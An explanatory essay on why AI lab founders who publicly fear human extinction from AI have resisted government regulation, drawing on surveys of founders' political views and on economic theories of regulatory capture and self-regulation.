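# Technology leaders who fear AI catastrophe yet distrust government regulation

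## Who fears AI catastrophe and also distrusts regulation?

Several people who build or finance advanced artificial intelligence believe it could lead to human extinction, and some of them have also argued against laws that might prevent this. This combination is odd, because people who expect a serious danger to the public usually want the state to deal with it. The case for state action seems unusually clear for extinction, since the danger falls on everybody and no company could pay compensation afterwards. A company that slows down for safety also loses ground to one that doesn't, which is a standard argument for a rule that binds both. Founders who fear extinction and still oppose such a rule therefore need to explain why, and they may well have good reasons.

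### The fear

AI catastrophe, in the strict sense, means human extinction, or a comparable and irreversible loss of human control, caused by advanced AI. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the best-known public expression of fear of such a catastrophe, a one-sentence declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

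According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the chief executives of three frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models): Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no leader of Meta did. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) also lists Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and now heads Microsoft's AI business.

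Signing the statement committed nobody to any law, and leaders who agreed about the danger already disagreed about the remedy. The organisers kept the text to one sentence to win broad agreement, and it proposes no measures and does not mention governments. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Altman did not sign that letter and, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

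The fears also differ more than the shared signature suggests. *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) reports that Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20% in February 2025. Amodei's October 2023 estimate of 10 to 25% covered anything that goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", including misuse by people or states, conflict among them, and a society that cannot cope. His full answer appears in journalist Garrison Lovely's compilation of technology executives' statements on extinction risk. Some of these outcomes fall outside AI catastrophe in the strict sense, so the two numbers are not estimates of the same event.

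### The rules, from lightest to heaviest

"Regulation" covers a lot of ground. The main options, in rough order of weight, are these:

- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law enforces. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, in which they undertook to police themselves, is a recent example.
- A company safety framework is a developer's own written policy, which links dangerous capabilities to safeguards that the developer says it will apply. It is more specific than a promise, but the company that wrote it can rewrite it.
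- Mandatory disclosure obliges a developer to publish its safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. The public learns more, and the developer can still release whatever it likes.
- Under a third-party audit, an outside body checks the company's safety claims. A stronger variant is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and staff.
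- Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its models cause. Courts act after the event, which is a real weakness where the event is extinction.
- Licensing means that a developer needs official permission, which the state can withdraw, to build or release certain models.
- A power to halt lets the government stop the training or release of a particular model. Amodei asked for such a power in November 2026, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported.

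An outright ban would go further than anything on this list. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The order is only rough, because much depends on what happens when a company fails to meet a requirement. Testing before release amounts to approval only if a bad result can legally block the release. An audit with no consequences may constrain a company less than a disclosure law with heavy fines.

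Real proposals also combine these options. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published earlier in 2026, proposes mandatory testing for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block release if the results were bad enough. The tester might be a public agency, modelled on the American aviation regulator, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The proposal therefore includes an audit and a power to block release, but not a general licence to develop AI.

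### What "distrust" can mean

The simplest form of distrust in regulation is to reject every item on the list that has legal force. AI lab leaders who fear extinction do not usually take this position.

More often they accept strong rules for future systems but resist them for present ones. In the 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for public oversight of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. According to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*, they wanted no licence or audit requirements for AI below that level. They also wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

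This position depends on where the line is drawn, because a model that becomes dangerous before people agree to call it superintelligent would be exempt. The three founders replied that applying the same standards to much weaker technology would draw attention away from the real threat. That is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody can recognise the threshold in time.

Others want binding rules, but later. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. He therefore backed disclosure laws first, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so that the evidence they produced would allow better-aimed laws afterwards. By 2026 he judged that the risks had arrived and it was time for binding regulation.

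A request for delay is easier to check than a general dislike of the state, because we can compare what the person was waiting for with what he did when it came. Amodei named a condition (risks that are "more definite") and did change his position. But the condition was loose, and he decided when it had been met. The essay is his own retrospective account, so it is decent evidence of his reasoning but weaker evidence that the delay was wise.

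### Who holds both views

Four founders of AI laboratories have put both the fear and some resistance to regulation on record in their own words.

| Person | Stated fear | Stated view of regulation | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2015: superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". May 2023: signed the extinction statement | 2023: no licences or audits below superintelligence. November 2023: no heavy regulation of current models, and probably none for the next couple of generations. November 2026: limits on how capable superintelligence becomes | Lovely; AI Business; The Business Times |
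| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | November 2026: something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" | 2023 and November 2026: the same joint texts as Altman | AI Business; The Business Times |
| Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI | May 2023: signed the extinction statement | 2023: the same joint text as Altman and Brockman | Center for AI Safety; AI Business |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2023: signed the extinction statement. October 2023: 10 to 25% chance of a civilisational catastrophe from all AI-related causes | November 2024: "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". 2026: binding tests and a power to block releases. November 2026: a power to halt development, but no general pause | Lovely; Amodei; The Business Times; Common Dreams |

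These leaders did not always express fear of catastrophe and distrust of regulation most strongly at the same time. In November 2023, Altman said that current models needed no heavy regulation, and in an interview that same month he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". Opposing strict rules against a catastrophe is consistent with no longer expecting one. The tension is much sharper in the 2023 joint post and extinction statement, where Altman and Sutskever affirmed the danger and also asked for an exemption for everything below superintelligence. Similarly to Altman in November, Amodei made his remark about not slowing down in an answer where he declined to repeat his estimate of the risk.

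Amodei and Altman have since become more supportive of government action. In September 2026 they told world leaders that AI could outrun humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). Amodei (2026) argued the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in capabilities, reversing his position of two years earlier. On 30 November he and Altman each published a further call for limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described the companies as begging for restraint and noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

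Some narrower distrust remains. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop the technology first. He wants the government to have blocking power, but only over the four risks on his list and with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, reflecting a worry about how officials would use it. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on superintelligence, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold.

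### People at the edge

Musk and Hassabis fear AI catastrophe, but they are not in the table because they do not distrust regulation. Musk signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month halt, and he responded favourably to Amodei's plan in September 2026 (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Both statements favour restraint, although his position has changed often. Hassabis has proposed new international institutions through which governments would monitor AI, with the physics laboratory CERN as one of his models. In November 2026 he endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Google, which owns his laboratory, fought SB 1047, a binding California safety bill, in 2024, but its lobbying does not prove what Hassabis himself thinks.

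Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, is a borderline case for a different reason. He has called AI an "existential risk", by which he meant "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", chiefly through deliberate misuse, which would be horrific but well short of extinction. He has also said that anything able to kill a million people "should be regulated", though he doubts that officials understand the technology well enough to write the rules. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, signed the extinction statement and distrusts any concentration of power over AI, public or private. The investor Peter Thiel seems to worry less about AI than about the world government that people might build to contain it.

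Most heads of the largest technology companies are not in this group because they do not fear AI catastrophe, at least in public. Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* found at the end of 2024 that Musk was the only current leader of such a company to call AI an existential risk explicitly. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips are used to train most large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, but in 2024 he said only that the next year's systems were nowhere near that kind of risk.

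These executives could oppose a safety law without contradicting themselves, since they don't expect the disaster it is meant to prevent. Lovely's compilation is good evidence of what they said, but weaker evidence of what they believe. Some of the quotations predate ChatGPT by years, and a few are hard to classify. Nadella, for instance, told another interviewer in 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. Sundar Pichai of Google named loss of control over the technology as its downside, but the broadcaster presented the exchange as a point about disinformation.

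Other investors fear catastrophe and want governments to act, so a financial stake in AI need not lead to distrust of the state. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, signed the extinction statement. He also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that asked for a six-month halt. Ian Hogarth, another investor, signed the extinction statement too, and within weeks became chair of the British government's AI taskforce.

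### How much so few people can show

The table has four names. A generous count would add Musk, Hassabis, Schmidt, Buterin and Thiel, but in a group of nine, one person changing their mind would still shift any percentage by eleven points. The four are also not independent. Three of them signed the same post, and Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the four founders' apparent agreement may partly reflect OpenAI's outlook in its early years.

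A list of people who hold both views also can't show whether fear of AI makes distrust of regulation more likely. That would take a defined population, such as every head of an AI company above a certain size, and a count of how many hold both views, only one, or neither. These nine are famous people who chose to speak, often with investors and lawmakers listening, and there is no good reason to treat them as typical of technology leaders. Their reasons for opposing licensing can still be good, even if only one founder gives them.

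## Why do technology founders distrust regulation?

Many technology founders distrusted regulation before AI catastrophe became a political issue. The best evidence is a February 2017 survey of founders and chief executives, which Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra report in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They argue that founders distrust regulation partly to protect profits and partly because of a predisposition, a lasting value that shapes a person's views on many policies. If they are right, a founder may resist AI rules because he already distrusted regulation in general, and we would learn little about AI from his resistance.

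### The 2017 survey

The researchers, two political scientists and a journalist, drew a random sample of 8,499 people listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They ran small trial surveys on some of these people, registered their predictions, and then approached a separate group of 4,245, of whom 691 (16%) replied. They dropped 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, which left 603. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 party donors and 1,636 members of the public in the same week.

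Most of the founders were millionaires, and their companies had raised more than $19.6 billion. Founders whose companies had shut down were under-represented, probably because their old email addresses no longer worked. The group leaned heavily Democratic. In 2016, 75% had supported Hillary Clinton and 9% Donald Trump.

One question offered four combinations of views on regulating business and on taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes:

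| | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) | Millionaires (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly, redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Don't regulate tightly, redistribute | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
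| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Founders were the only one of these groups in which a majority wanted redistribution without tight regulation, though about a fifth of founders wanted tight regulation.

The founders' distrust of regulation was also not libertarianism in the usual sense. Only 23.5% of them agreed that they would like to live in a society where the government does nothing beyond defence and policing, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats. Among founders, 82% supported universal health care even if it raised taxes, and 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above a million dollars.

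In *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020), Malhotra describes the outlook as letting markets operate and redistributing income afterwards. This approach is coherent for harms that money can repair, such as a lost job, but it gives a founder who fears extinction no reason to oppose preventive rules.

### The rules that founders disliked most

Founders were most hostile to regulation of hiring and firing. Some 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should make it easier, while majorities of Democratic donors and ordinary Democrats wanted it to be harder. Similarly, 74% of founders wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Among founders, 70% said the government should not regulate Uber, the ride-hailing company, as strictly as taxis.

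Broockman and colleagues combined such questions into an index of support for regulation. Founders scored below ordinary Republicans and close to Republican donors. But several of the items concern labour law and the gig economy, where founders of growing companies deal with government most often. A founder can want the freedom to dismiss a bad employee and still accept that an outsider should test a dangerous product. The index is good evidence that founders dislike rules about how they manage people, but weaker evidence that they dislike safety rules.

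### Is it just self-interest?

An obvious objection is that founders are "opportunistically liberal", taking liberal positions except when regulation hurts their companies. Ferenstein, the journalist on the team, admits in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics* that this could be true. But he says the dozens of founders he interviewed had a coherent philosophy built on great optimism about the future, and that 80% of those surveyed put economic growth ahead of policies that would increase equality but slow growth.

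The interviews don't settle much, because an intelligent person can also build a coherent philosophy around a financial interest. Optimism also doesn't easily explain why leaders who fear AI catastrophe distrust regulation. An optimist about technology has a reason to dismiss both the danger and the regulator, but Altman and Amodei signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

The experiments are more informative. The researchers asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Among ordinary voters, only 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought Uber's pricing was fair, and majorities in both parties thought the florists' pricing was unfair.

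If founders were only defending their own industry, we would expect them to have judged florists less favourably. The florist question is therefore a step towards testing whether their position is principled, meaning that it rests on reasons they would still accept if their interests were reversed. But the question only removes the technology industry's interest. It doesn't really reverse the founders' own, because they set prices for a living, as florists do. A harder test would ask them about a price rise they have to pay, such as a supplier of computing power charging start-ups more at busy times. The florist question is also about fairness rather than law, and people who think a price is fair could hold any view on safety testing.

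The union question had a similar design. Founders have less to lose from public-sector unions than from private-sector ones, yet nearly as many wanted public-sector unions to have less influence (72%) as wanted this for private-sector unions (76%).

Broockman and colleagues then compared attitudes to regulating six areas, three in technology (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three outside it (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). Respondents said whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease. On a scale from 0 to 1, founders were 0.083 points more opposed to regulating the non-technology areas than Democratic donors and voters were. The gap was only 0.012 points wider for technology, a difference that could easily be chance. If founders opposed regulation only out of self-interest, the gap on technology should have been much wider. The researchers added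 this analysis at a reviewer's suggestion, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the tests they had registered in advance.

The averages behind this comparison matter more for AI than the gap. If 0 stands for "increase", 0.5 for "stay the same" and 1 for "decrease", as the coding implies, the regression results put the average founder at about 0.28 on regulating finance, insurance and oil, and at about 0.35 on regulating drones, self-driving cars and internet data. Both averages fall on the side of more regulation. Founders who rejected "tight" regulation of business in general still leaned towards extra rules when asked about specific products, including products from their own industry, though less strongly than Democrats did.

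In March 2018 the researchers also surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, which produces the most technology founders in America. Among computer science students, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, almost the same share as among founders, compared with 39% of biology students. They also agreed with founders about florists and Uber. Because the computer science students had no companies to protect, their answers suggest that the industry attracts people who already hold such views.

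The researchers acknowledge that the students may have been thinking of their future careers, but reply that this would not explain why students who are likely to become rich support taxing the rich, or why they side with florists. That seems right, though it answers only the crudest version of the objection. The computer science students held views on labour unions similar to those of other Democrats, so at least one part of the founders' outlook probably develops later, through experience or self-interest.

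These tests make it hard to believe that founders' views are only a defence of the technology industry, but they cannot measure how much of the distrust is sincere. Broockman told Gelfand he was sure that self-interest explained at least some of it.

There is also reason to expect self-interest to weigh more heavily in the AI debate than in the survey. Broockman and colleagues note that values can prevail over even strong self-interest when a person's choice is unlikely to affect the outcome. Answering an anonymous questionnaire costs the respondent nothing and changes no law. But the head of a frontier developer who lobbies on a bill about his own models might change the result, and his company would bear the cost.

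### The distrust depends on the industry

The most relevant finding comes from a small change in the wording of one question. The researchers asked whether government regulation of business "does more harm than good", and for some respondents they replaced "business" with a particular industry. The averages below are calculated from the published regression results, on a scale from 1 (least agreement) to 4 (most).

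| Regulation of... does more harm than good | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Democrats (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| business | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| the technology industry | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| the pharmaceutical industry | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |
| the financial industry | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |

Founders leaned slightly against regulating business in general but clearly favoured regulating banks and drug companies. Their agreement with a statement against regulation fell by 0.50 points when it named finance and by 0.37 when it named pharmaceuticals, but rose by 0.28 when it named technology. Founders and ordinary Democrats had almost identical views on regulating business in general, but founders supported regulating banks more.

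So founders' distrust of regulation varies by industry. One explanation is that they accept regulation where they can see harm. The 2008 financial crisis was less than a decade old, and people understand that a bad drug can kill. If that is the reason, founders should become more willing to accept AI regulation as they come to see AI as dangerous, and Amodei's move towards binding rules by 2026 would fit this explanation.

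But that reading is an inference, because nobody asked the founders why they answered that way. They may have found it easier to accept rules for other people's industries. They may also know more about the costs of regulation in their own field, or resent banks and drug companies as established rivals to start-ups. The answers of ordinary Democrats and Democratic donors shifted in the same directions, which is evidence against pure self-interest as the explanation, though both groups shifted less than founders did on finance and pharmaceuticals. The differences are also based on only 439 founders, split across four versions of the question.

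Even if visible harm is the right explanation, it is only partly encouraging. The public came to want banks and drugs regulated after banks had failed and drugs had injured people. A founder who waits for comparable evidence of AI catastrophe would wait too long, unless smaller accidents or test results persuade him first.

### Does running a business create the distrust?

Founders may also learn to distrust regulators from dealing with them. In *The Politics of Small Business Owners*, Malhotra, Margalit and Shi (2025) examine this possibility among small-business owners rather than technology founders. In early 2024, they surveyed 701 owners found through the records of the Paycheck Protection Program, an American pandemic loan scheme, and compared them with 1,586 people who had never owned a business.

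Business owners with employees scored 17.7 points more Republican than non-owners on a hundred-point scale of party identification, and 10.2 points more after adjustment for income, education and other characteristics. Owners who worked alone did not differ from non-owners. We would expect this pattern if the burden of regulation comes from payroll, labour law and workplace rules, which matter mostly to people who employ others.

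The researchers then asked whether conservative people are the ones who choose to start businesses. Three personality traits that might lead someone to own a business did not explain the pattern. Owners were more individualistic and more willing to take risks, but neither trait predicted party. Belief in hard work did, but owners held it no more strongly than other people.

People who took over an existing business also leaned at least as Republican as people who had founded one, although they had presumably chosen ownership less deliberately. Doctors who practised alone, and so probably owned their practices, were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be registered Republicans than other doctors, after similar adjustments.

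Employers leaned more towards the Republicans than non-owners did, but this difference disappeared once Malhotra and colleagues included attitudes to regulation in the analysis. When they asked Republicans to explain their party loyalty in their own words, 31% of employers mentioned regulation or the size of government, compared with 13% of people who had never owned a business.

These results suggest that experience changes minds, but they do not prove it. Only 0.32% of the invited owners ended up in the sample, and the researchers call their work descriptive rather than causal. Their index of attitudes to regulation combines opinions about policy with reports of how regulation affects the respondent's own job, so owners would score higher on it almost by definition. People who take over a family firm have also often grown up around business and may have absorbed its politics early.

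The comparison with former owners is especially hard to interpret. Before adjustment, current owners were 11.7 points more Republican than people who had never owned a business, while former owners were only 2.2 points more so. Malhotra and colleagues take this as a sign that experience matters. But if owning a business taught people something lasting about regulation, we might expect them to remember it after they sold up. Self-interest seems to explain the smaller gap at least as well, since former owners no longer bear the costs of regulation.

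It is also unclear how far the study applies to AI laboratories. The technology founders of 2017 were employers too, and they still voted heavily Democratic, so running a company had not moved them to the right on every issue. The burden of regulation may not be heaviest for large companies either. Malhotra and colleagues cite the economists Trebbi and Zhang, who found that compliance costs rise with the size of a business until about 500 employees and then fall. The largest frontier developers are well past that size.

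### Selection, experience and interest

There are therefore three plausible sources of the distrust, and they predict different behaviour from an AI leader.

| Explanation | Source of the distrust | Best evidence | What we should see in an AI leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who already favour markets and entrepreneurs go into technology | Computer science students resemble founders before they own anything | Distrust that predates the company and continues after he leaves it |
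| Experience | Dealing with rules teaches owners that they are costly or badly made | Owners with employees lean right, while owners without them do not | Specific complaints about rules he has had to follow |
| Interest | Rules cost the founder's company money or freedom | Current owners lean further right than former ones | Opposition that follows the cost of each rule to his company |

Selection is the best-supported explanation for technology founders as a group, mainly because of the evidence from students. The evidence for experience comes mostly from other kinds of business, and the data do not separate its effect well from that of interest. Experience also does not easily explain the positions of 2023, when Altman and his co-founders asked for an exemption for systems below superintelligence. American developers then faced hardly any AI-specific law, although they could have drawn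 on experience with other rules.

These three reasons can operate together. A person who likes markets may start a company, have a bad experience with an inspector, and then find that the policies he favors on principle also protect his profits. Each reason would make the others more convincing to him, and he might not know which came first. A general survey can't separate them in one person, because that requires a record of what he supported when his interests changed.

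### What nobody has asked founders

The 2017 data are old for a question about AI. The sample came from people listed in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the survey took place years before ChatGPT. No question concerned AI catastrophe or any other irreversible harm. The closest were about drones and self-driving cars, which can kill people but not on a scale that threatens civilisation.

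The industry's politics may also have changed. *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra, 2023) described growing hostility between technology companies and the Biden administration, which had brought an antitrust case against Google. Malhotra suspected that technology elites had also moved right on newer issues such as pandemic restrictions and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence for this. Some prominent leaders did move right, but their cases are weak evidence about the several thousand other founders.

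No published survey from 2024 to 2026 appears to have asked a sample of founders or investors about both AI risk and AI regulation. The closest substitutes cover other groups. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and reports that, on the whole, they were not concerned. But researchers are a different population from the people who own and run the companies, and their low concern is not evidence of how founders who are concerned think about the state.

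The missing survey would not be difficult to design. It could ask founders and investors on a current list how likely they think AI catastrophe is, and whether they support specific measures such as mandatory disclosure, pre-deployment testing and licensing. It could also repeat the 2017 wording experiment with "the AI industry" as one of the options. If founders who fear catastrophe answered that version the way founders earlier answered about banks, their general distrust of regulation would not be much of an obstacle to AI rules.

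## What separates a principled position from a strategic one?

A founder's position is principled if he would hold it for the same reasons even if his interests were reversed, and strategic if he holds it because it serves his commercial or political interests. We can't tell from this whether the position is correct. The exemption that Altman and his co-founders wanted for everything below superintelligence suited their company, whose products all fell below that line, but it may still have been good policy. A sincere founder can also be badly wrong. We should therefore judge an argument about AI law on its premises and evidence, regardless of who makes it.

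Sincerity matters when we have to take the speaker's word for something. The head of an AI lab may say that a proposed test would miss the real dangers, and outsiders without access to his models can't easily check. He may also promise to stop if a model turns out to be dangerous, but that promise is worth little if he made it only to keep lawmakers away.

### How asking for regulation can pay

For half a century, economists have distrusted the inference that a founder who asks for regulation must be sincere because regulation costs companies money. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the regulator or rule that governs it.

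Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He thought that most industries would rather have control of entry than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. The American Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each loses only a little and has no reason to study the subject, while the firms that gain have a lot at stake and can help pay for election campaigns.

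Requiring a licence to train frontier models would control who can enter the market, whatever it did for safety. A founder who already has the computers and staff to qualify might support the requirement to keep competitors out.

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A $10 million safety audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Genuine safety rules can have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American regulators require proof that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. *Macro-Prudential AI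 Governance* (2026) raises the same worry about AI, where perhaps only the large laboratories could afford heavy compliance costs.

The cheapest regulation for an established company is a law that copies what it already does, because the company avoids spending more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. A former congressional staffer described this motive for backing such a law in Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), an interview study of industry influence on American AI policy.

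Companies can also regulate themselves to forestall a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest in which the public must spend time and money to campaign for a law. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If the industry voluntarily provides protection worth 7, the law would add only 3, and nobody will spend 4 to get it. The industry avoids the stricter law, and the public gains 7 instead of 6.

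So a strategic motive can leave the public better off, at least in this simple case. Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of that threat, and where it rose, firms released fewer toxic chemicals. But the public benefits only if the protection lasts. If the company withdraws it after the campaigners stop, the public has to pay for the campaign anyway, and with AI it might not get the chance to campaign again.

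Stigler's theory is easy to overuse. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that businesses often fight costly rules and lose. They also note that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, removing the barriers that had supposedly protected established firms.

Stigler's evidence was also weak. He found that states with shorter rail journeys, where trucks competed more directly with trains, set stricter weight limits on trucks, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese reply that thinly populated states would have both longer rail journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so their looser limits may have been sensible policy.

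Their objection that matters most for AI is that a rule can serve both an industry and the public. A mandatory test before release might hold back a start-up and also prevent a disaster. In an essay for the economics site ProMarket, Coglianese adds that Stigler wrote about "the industry" as if it had one interest, when businesses often disagree about a rule. To find a founder's motive for his position, we need to know how the rule would affect his company and its nearest competitors.

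### Are extinction warnings marketing?

Critics of the AI laboratories often say that talk of extinction is good for business. A machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful, so the warning also advertises the technology to investors. It may also persuade lawmakers to license the technology, which would protect the companies that already have it. It may distract from harms that AI causes now, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy.

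*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe serves the industry's interests. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that the doomsday narrative encourages investment, weakens calls for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote that companies use the narrative to look safety-minded while escaping pressure over present harms. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called it a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

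There are good reasons to worry about regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three features that make AI prone to it: the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise their own ignorance then ask the dominant companies for advice.

But the critics say that the same warnings both weaken regulation and produce too much of it. Both claims can be true only if the rules apply mainly to someone else or take effect later. That is possible, and we can check it by reading what a founder asked for.

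Swoboda and colleagues, who are mostly philosophers, examine the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They restate it as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that these effects, if they exist, distract people from present harms.

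They find little evidence for most of this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is ChatGPT, which both attracted money and frightened people. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy typically played down the dangers of their products. A company that warned of catastrophe to avoid regulation would also be taking a strange risk, because frightened voters tend to want more regulation now. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

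The second premise is also weak, since attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction. But overall they judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported".

The argument seems right about California, where lawmakers plainly had time to consider present harms. It is weaker on investment, because a lack of evidence that warnings attract money doesn't show that they don't. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so by the standards they apply to executives, we should check their reasoning carefully. Their analysis also concerns effects rather than the motives founders are accused of. A founder might try to distract people and fail, or distract them without meaning to.

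The behaviour of other companies is better evidence about motives. Apart from Musk, the heads of the largest technology companies have mostly played down the danger. If the warnings were good advertising, Microsoft and Nvidia would presumably have used them too. But a young laboratory may benefit from alarm that would put off an established software company's customers.

Some founders also voiced the fear before they had anything to sell. Altman's warning of February 2015 came before OpenAI existed, so he can't have been protecting a product. But a new laboratory needs donors and researchers, and a grave danger gives them a good reason to join. If the fear was a sales pitch, he dropped it in November 2023, when ChatGPT was a year old and he had a product to sell. He returned to stark warnings in 2026, so the timing doesn't fit neatly with either a principled or a strategic explanation.

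### What the industry has lobbied for

If the laboratories wanted regulation as a barrier to entry, we would expect the industry to lobby for strict rules. Wei and colleagues examined this in 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One said that companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because they had not yet successfully commercialised their products. Another, an economist, said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

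*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) supports the economist's point. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and very little to run for each extra customer, which pushes the market towards a natural monopoly even without regulation. A licence adds little protection against a start-up that could never afford the training, but it may matter much more against a well-funded competitor a year behind. Vipra and Korinek also warn that leading companies might use strategic lobbying to keep others out.

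Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private. One congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. A company can praise regulation under its own name and pay an association to oppose it, so a founder's speeches are a poor guide to his position.

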